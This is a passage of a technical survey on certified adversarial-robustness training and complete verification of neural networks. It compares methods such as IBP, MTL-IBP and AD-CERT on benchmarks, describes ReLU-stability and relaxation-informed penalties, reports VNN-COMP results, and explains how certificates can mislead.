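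The KL divergence measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are the same. The ordinary attack loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows, whereas matching the teacher's probabilities gives the margin a finite target. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and a rival 0.1, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2.

### Results on the standard benchmarks

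CTBench (ICML 2025) uses CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with more than ten million parameters, and the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each table entry gives natural accuracy, measured on unperturbed images, followed by certified accuracy, both in per cent. The AD-CERT results come from the AD-CERT paper, which uses the same architecture and training library but a different verifier.

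| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.5 / ≈0 | 99.4 / ≈0 | 88.7 / ≈0 | 78.7 / ≈0 | 46.8 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.9 / 98.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.9 / 98.2 | 98.5 / 93.9 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| SABR | 99.1 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.7 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
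| TAPS | 99.2 / 98.5 | 98.6 / 94.0 | 74.4 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 28.6 / 21.6 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.2 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.9 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| AD-CERT | 99.3 / 98.5 | 98.9 / 94.0 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

Mixing in an attack helps most at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP gains more than eight points over IBP in certified accuracy and eleven in natural accuracy. At 8/255, the two methods certify almost the same share of images.

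Many of the remaining failures may have little to do with the choice of loss. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on MNIST at radius 0.3. Each failed to certify about 620 of the 10,000 test images, and 452 were uncertified for all six. If failures were independent across networks, that overlap should be zero.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. Kaulen and colleagues ran 300 trials per method and benchmark, then chose settings that compare well with the CTBench results:

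| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 56.1 / 34.3 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

On TinyImageNet, retuning raised SABR's natural accuracy by more than eleven points and its certified accuracy by more than six. Retuned MTL-IBP also certifies more images there than AD-CERT. The AD-CERT paper compares its method with the older CTBench figures, and in that comparison its gains over the best earlier ReLU networks are all below 0.5 points. Kaulen and colleagues use 0.5 points as the threshold for a significant difference because random seeds alone can cause that much variation.

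All these accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the images they use for the final evaluation. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate validation images instead, the CIFAR-10 results at 2/255 were worse along the whole trade-off between natural and certified accuracy.

### The price in natural accuracy

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reaches a natural accuracy of 91.3%. At radius 8/255, PGD training reaches 78.7% and MTL-IBP reaches 54.3%. Resisting attacks therefore lowers accuracy by about 13 points, and making that resistance provable lowers it by another 24. At radius 2/255, the losses are about 3 and 10 points. On MNIST at radius 0.1, MTL-IBP is only 0.3 points less accurate than ordinary training.

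Much of the loss comes from the limits IBP places on the weights. Training can tighten interval bounds by shrinking weights or switching off neurons, but either can remove information the classifier needs. Mao and colleagues used a linear approximation of each network to measure how close its IBP bounds were to the best possible bounds. At small radii, the networks with the loosest IBP bounds had the highest certified accuracy, which suggests that a stronger verifier can make up for weaker regularisation. At large radii, the relationship was less clear, and reducing regularisation could lower certified accuracy.

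Interval analysis also has a limit that no choice of training loss removes. A theorem in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) links imprecision to networks' ability to give the same output for different inputs. For example, the network $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, which computes $|x|$, outputs 1 at both $x=-1$ and $x=1$. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the true output is at most 0.5, but IBP bounds each neuron separately by 0.5, so its upper bound on the sum is 1. If a classifier changed its answer at an output of 0.5, the input $x=0$ would be safe up to a radius of 0.5, but IBP could certify it only up to 0.25.

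A different network might represent nearly the same function with tighter intervals. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that IBP-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. The proof doesn't guarantee that training can find such networks at a practical size. Finding them is harder when networks are deep, because IBP's error grows exponentially with the number of layers.

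A different architecture can avoid part of the problem. SortNet, which limits how fast its outputs can change with the input, certifies 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255 and has a natural accuracy of 54.8%. Its certified accuracy is more than four points above AD-CERT's, so the plateau at about 35% is not a limit of the dataset. But at 2/255, SortNet certifies only 56.9%, far less than the methods that mix attacks and intervals certify.

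### Branch and bound during training

Splitting the input box during training is a compromise between IBP and an exact solver. In the original one-input network, one split at $x=0$ raised the IBP bound from −0.5 to the exact minimum of 0.5, so two interval passes replace a mixed-integer program. The gradient from the worse half lowers only $a$, as the exact update does.

The number of boxes limits this approach. Halving every coordinate once gives 64 boxes for six inputs but $2^{784}$ for an MNIST image. Splitting therefore suits control problems, where the input may be a handful of positions and speeds. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) applies branch and bound to the training of neural controllers. Proving Lyapunov stability requires a function, similar to a measure of energy, that decreases as the system moves towards its target. The proof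 must cover a whole region of states, not just small boxes around training examples.

For a problem like this, training can begin with a few large boxes and split only those whose bounds still violate the condition. The splits stay valid after a weight update, as they do in a stored search tree, so training can keep all the boxes and recompute only their bounds.

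## Training networks that an exact solver can check

The practical way to use an exact solver with image classifiers is to run it only after training. Training uses a loss that is fast to compute, plus penalties that make the finished network easier to verify.

The two-neuron network with margin $2.5-h_1-h_2$ shows what makes a network easy to verify. Over the box from −1 to 1 both neurons were unstable, and the solver needed five linear programs. Suppose instead that $x_1$ lies between 0.6 and 1 and $x_2$ between −0.4 and 0.4. Then $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ both lie between 0.2 and 1.4, so both neurons are always on and the margin is

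$$2.5-(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2.5-2x_1 .$$

No binary variables remain, so solving one linear program gives the exact minimum of 0.5. IBP gives a lower bound of only 2.5 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −0.3, because it does not account for the cancellation of $x_2$. A network can therefore be easy for an exact solver to verify even when interval bounds fail to certify it.

Training cannot shrink the box, but it can change the weights to similar effect. Adding 2 to each neuron's input keeps both neurons on over the whole original box. If the constant in the margin also rises from 2.5 to 6.5, the margin becomes $2.5-2x_1$ throughout the box and its minimum is still 0.5. However, the network is now linear over the box. At a small radius, this often does little harm to a classifier's accuracy, since the classifier mainly has to be nonlinear between images, not within the box around each one. At larger radii, the restriction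 is more likely to reduce accuracy.

### The ReLU-stability penalty

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained networks against PGD attacks and added a penalty for each hidden neuron:

$$-\tanh(1+\underline s\,\overline s).$$

The product of the two limits is negative for an unstable neuron, so the penalty approaches 1 when the limits are far from zero on opposite sides. It approaches −1 for a clearly stable neuron. Counting unstable neurons directly would give no useful gradient.

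The penalty has the most effect on neurons that are already close to stable. Its derivative with respect to the upper limit is 0.30 when the limits are −0.5 and 0.5, 0.02 when they are −2 and 2, and practically zero when they are −10 and 10.

The limits come from interval arithmetic, which may label a stable neuron unstable but never the reverse. The penalty therefore covers every unstable neuron and some stable ones. To reduce this error, Xiao and colleagues also used a tighter version that treats neurons known to be on as linear and multiplies their weights through to earlier layers. In the small box above, this cancels $x_2$ and gives the exact bound of 0.5. On one digit network, the tighter version overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer by 37%, compared with 121% for plain intervals. It needs more memory, so the batch size fell from 128 to 16 on colour images.

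### Removing weights and neurons

Sparse weights also help because they simplify the linear programs the solver handles. Adversarial training already encourages sparsity to some extent. In a linear model, a perturbation of radius $\varepsilon$ changes the output by at most $\varepsilon\sum_k|w_k|$, so training against the worst case penalises the same sum as L1 regularisation.

This alone was not enough. The table shows the results on digits at radius 0.1 as Xiao and colleagues added measures one at a time. They removed weights smaller than 0.001. They also replaced neurons that were on for under 10% of the training images with zero, and those that were off for under 10% with the identity function. The build time includes bound tightening.

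| Training, each row adding a measure | Unstable neurons | Build, seconds | Solve, seconds | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,518 | 651 | 2,970 | 99.17% | 19.00% |
| L1 regularisation | 505 | 79 | 22 | 99.00% | 82.17% |
| Small weights removed | 503 | 19 | 11.7 | 98.99% | 89.13% |
| Rarely switching neurons replaced | 278 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 98.94% | 91.58% |
| Stability penalty | 101 | 5.0 | 0.49 | 98.68% | 94.33% |

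The first row covers only 100 images, with a time limit of one hour per image. The other rows cover all 10,000 test images, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Removing small weights halved the solving time but hardly changed the number of unstable neurons, so that number alone does not determine how hard a program is to solve.

The stability penalty made solving 13 times as fast, but the average total time, including the build, fell only about threefold, from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds. On a larger network, solving took 0.27 seconds and building took 157 seconds.

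At 5.5 seconds per image, checking the test set takes about 15 hours, but checking every training image on each of a hundred passes would still take more than a year.

The penalty raised certified accuracy by almost three points because the solver could now certify images on which it had previously run out of time. The network did not become noticeably more robust, since accuracy under PGD was 95.12% without the penalty and 95.13% with it.

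On colour images at radius 8/255, the penalty lowered clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD much more. Clean accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5% and PGD accuracy from 31.3% to 26.8%, while certified accuracy rose from 7.1% to 20.3% and the number of unstable neurons fell from 666 to 54. Plain IBP training now does better on both clean and certified accuracy, though on a much larger network.

For users who cannot retrain their network, Plate and colleagues describe exact compression, which removes neurons that are off throughout the input domain and merges a layer into the next one if all its neurons are stable. This preserves the network's outputs on that domain. Removing small weights can change the outputs, so anyone who prunes a network this way has to certify the pruned version and deploy that one.

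### Putting the relaxation into the loss

Stability is only part of what makes a mixed-integer program easy, because the solver also benefits from a tight linear relaxation. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, adds both to the training loss. A surrogate is a network that stands in for an expensive or unknown function, so that a solver can then optimise over it. The paper tests three penalties:

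- **Bound width** is the average distance between a neuron's limits, $\overline s-\underline s$.
- **Distance to stability** is the average of $\min(-\underline s,\,\overline s)$ over the hidden neurons, with zero for stable ones.
- **LP gap** is the difference between the network's output at a training input and the lowest output that the linear relaxation allows at the same input.

Backpropagation through an interval pass gives the gradients of the bound width and the distance to stability. For the LP gap, the training code solves a linear program and reads off its dual variables, or shadow prices. The shadow price $\nu_j$ of neuron $j$ is the rate at which the relaxed optimum changes when the neuron's offset increases. The derivative with respect to an incoming weight is $\nu_j$ times the relaxed value that the weight multiplies. Training therefore needs no gradient through the solver's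 own steps. (The paper's derivation drops a minus sign, so implementers should check the solver's sign convention by changing one offset slightly.)

For the input $(1,0)$ in the two-neuron network, with the original limits of −2 and 2, the true margin is 0.5 and the relaxed margin is −0.5, so the LP gap is 1. Raising the first neuron's offset by a small amount $t$ lowers the true margin by $t$ but the relaxed margin by only $0.5t$. The gap shrinks by $0.5t$, and training moves the neuron towards being always on.

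This calculation holds the limits constant, although the offset shifts them too. When the shift is included, the gap shrinks by only $0.25t$. Tsay adds the bound-width penalty to approximate the missing part of the gradient. The penalty cannot correct the error in this example, because both limits move by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change. The combination is better seen as a useful heuristic than as a close approximation of the full gradient.

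It works well in the experiments. The next table covers networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons that approximate the two-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test function with many local minima. The solver had 30 minutes to minimise each network's output. All penalties have a strength of 0.0001. The last two columns show values relative to training without a penalty, averaged over three test functions.

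| Penalty | Unstable neurons | LP gap | Solve, seconds | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 778 | over 1,800 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 regularisation | 123 | 89 | 1,304 | 33 | 1.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues' penalty | 125 | 741 | over 1,800 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Distance to stability | 101 | 12.7 | 492 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| Bound width | 99 | 8.5 | 470 | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| LP gap | 125 | 0.02 | 592 | 0.90 | 10.9 |
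| Bound width and LP gap | 100 | 0.00 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 10.3 |

The LP-gap penalty almost closed the gap but left every neuron unstable, while the bound-width penalty partly closed the gap and stabilised some neurons. Using both penalties reduced the solving time to 2.5 seconds without increasing the test error. At ten times the strength, solving took 0.2 seconds but the average error was 3.75 times the baseline, and at a hundred times the strength the error was 43 times the baseline. L1 regularisation looks worse partly because Tsay did not divide it by the number of weights, so equal strengths are not directly comparable.

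Short solving times can also mean that a network has stopped learning. In a task about where to build facilities, a strongly L1-regularised network took 0.03 seconds to solve, but its prediction error was ten times the baseline and its output was nearly constant. On a deeper network for the same task, the bound-width penalty cut the solving time from 702 to 0.19 seconds and slightly lowered the error.

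These are regression networks with 50 to 250 hidden neurons, so the speedups may not carry over to image classifiers. The bound-width and stability penalties should transfer most easily because they need only an interval pass over the box around each example, which IBP training already performs. The LP-gap penalty is harder to use at scale because it requires solving a linear program in each training step, and it made training take about ten times as long even on these small networks.

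The difference in domains may also explain why the penalty of Xiao and colleagues failed here. A surrogate's limits must cover the whole input domain and are often far from zero, where that penalty has almost no gradient. In robustness problems, the inputs cover only a small box around an image, and many neurons are already close to stable. The older penalty may therefore perform better for robustness than this comparison suggests.

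### The final check

The final check can use the same order of methods as a warm-started solve:

1. Fix the weights, radius, test images and time limit.
2. Count every image that the network misclassifies without a perturbation as refuted.
3. On each of the other images, run PGD, then first-order bounds, then an exact search, and stop as soon as one of them settles the image.
4. Report the certified, refuted and undecided shares together with the time limit and the hardware.

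Finishing with an exact search also makes the result depend less on the training method. Xiao and colleagues describe two relaxations that each certified less than 10% of the images when the network had been trained with the other.

Their results show why all three shares matter. The solver had 120 seconds per image, and the refuted share includes images that the network misclassified before any perturbation.

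| Network | Certified | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, radius 0.1, no stability penalty | 91.58% | 5.55% | 2.87% |
| Digits, radius 0.1, with penalty | 94.33% | 5.62% | 0.05% |
| Digits, radius 0.3, no stability penalty | 77.99% | 16.17% | 5.84% |
| Digits, radius 0.3, with penalty | 80.68% | 18.30% | 1.02% |
| Colour, radius 8/255, no stability penalty | 7.09% | 66.54% | 26.37% |
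| Colour, radius 8/255, with penalty | 20.27% | 77.26% | 2.47% |

On the colour network without the penalty, PGD found adversarial examples for 68.72% of the images, more than the exact solver did. The solver therefore timed out on at least 2% of the images even though an attack could have settled them.

### What complete verifiers can handle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition tests verifiers each year on the same problems and comparable hardware. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had eleven teams and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Its 3,618 problems cover 553 networks, from about 100 parameters to 138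 million, and the time limits average about two and a half minutes.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Colour images, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 101 seconds |
| Colour images, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 101 seconds |
| Large image classifier, VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 | 20 minutes |

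These are time limits, not solving times, and verifiers may be unable to settle every problem on a network included in the competition. The limits still show that a final check is feasible. With a limit of 101 seconds per image, checking 10,000 test images takes at most 12 days on one machine.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines the first-order bounds and cuts described earlier with branch and bound on a GPU. For smaller networks, it also uses a mixed-integer program with neuron limits from α-CROWN. SuperSimple, which runs only PGD, CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, came ninth out of 13. The ranking is a poor measure of speed because Ladner and colleagues gave ten points for every correct answer within the time limit, however long it took. It also depends on how many benchmarks each tool entered.

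### How a certificate can mislead

A MIP solver accepts small violations of its constraints, so a reported lower bound of 0.0000001 is weak evidence that the margin is positive. Requiring a bound well above the solver's tolerance is safer. Tolerances can also cause false refutations. In the two-neuron network with both neurons always on, the margin is at least 0.5 as long as $x_1$ does not exceed 1. A solver that accepts $x_1=1.00001$ can report a margin of 0.49998 and wrongly refute that bound.

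Earlier editions of the competition allowed such tolerances, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed inputs and reran the network on it with fixed software. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

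Rounding causes a related problem. Most verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, where the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A GPU, a CPU and the verifier may therefore compute slightly different margins for the same input. Using the same software each time makes a result reproducible, as the competition organisers note, but does not prove that it holds on other systems. A verifier can account for rounding in its own bounds, and PyRAT's developers say that their tool, which came third, does this on CPUs. A proof about the deployed network must also account for rounding in the network's calculations.

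Bugs are another risk. The tool ACT looks for them by running sample inputs through the network and checking whether any neuron value falls outside the computed bounds, which would expose an error. Users should also check which guarantee a tool offers. SobolBox can report that a property holds after sampling and local optimisation, an approach its developer describes as high-confidence but unsound. Two other entrants include methods with only probabilistic guarantees.

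Counting timeouts as robust can reverse a comparison between networks. On colour images at radius 8/255, the network trained without the stability penalty would score 33.46% and the one trained with it 22.74%, but their certified shares are 7.09% and 20.27%. The same reversal occurs on digits at radius 0.3.

If a trainer uses the test images to choose the radius or the training settings, each certificate is still valid, but the certified share overestimates accuracy on new images, as with the benchmark results in the previous section. Suppose that 20 networks all have a true certified accuracy of 60% and that a trainer tests each on 1,000 images. If their results varied independently, the best would score about 63% by chance. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because networks tend to fail on the same images. The trainer can avoid this bias by choosing all the settings on other images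 and then running the exact check on the test images only once.
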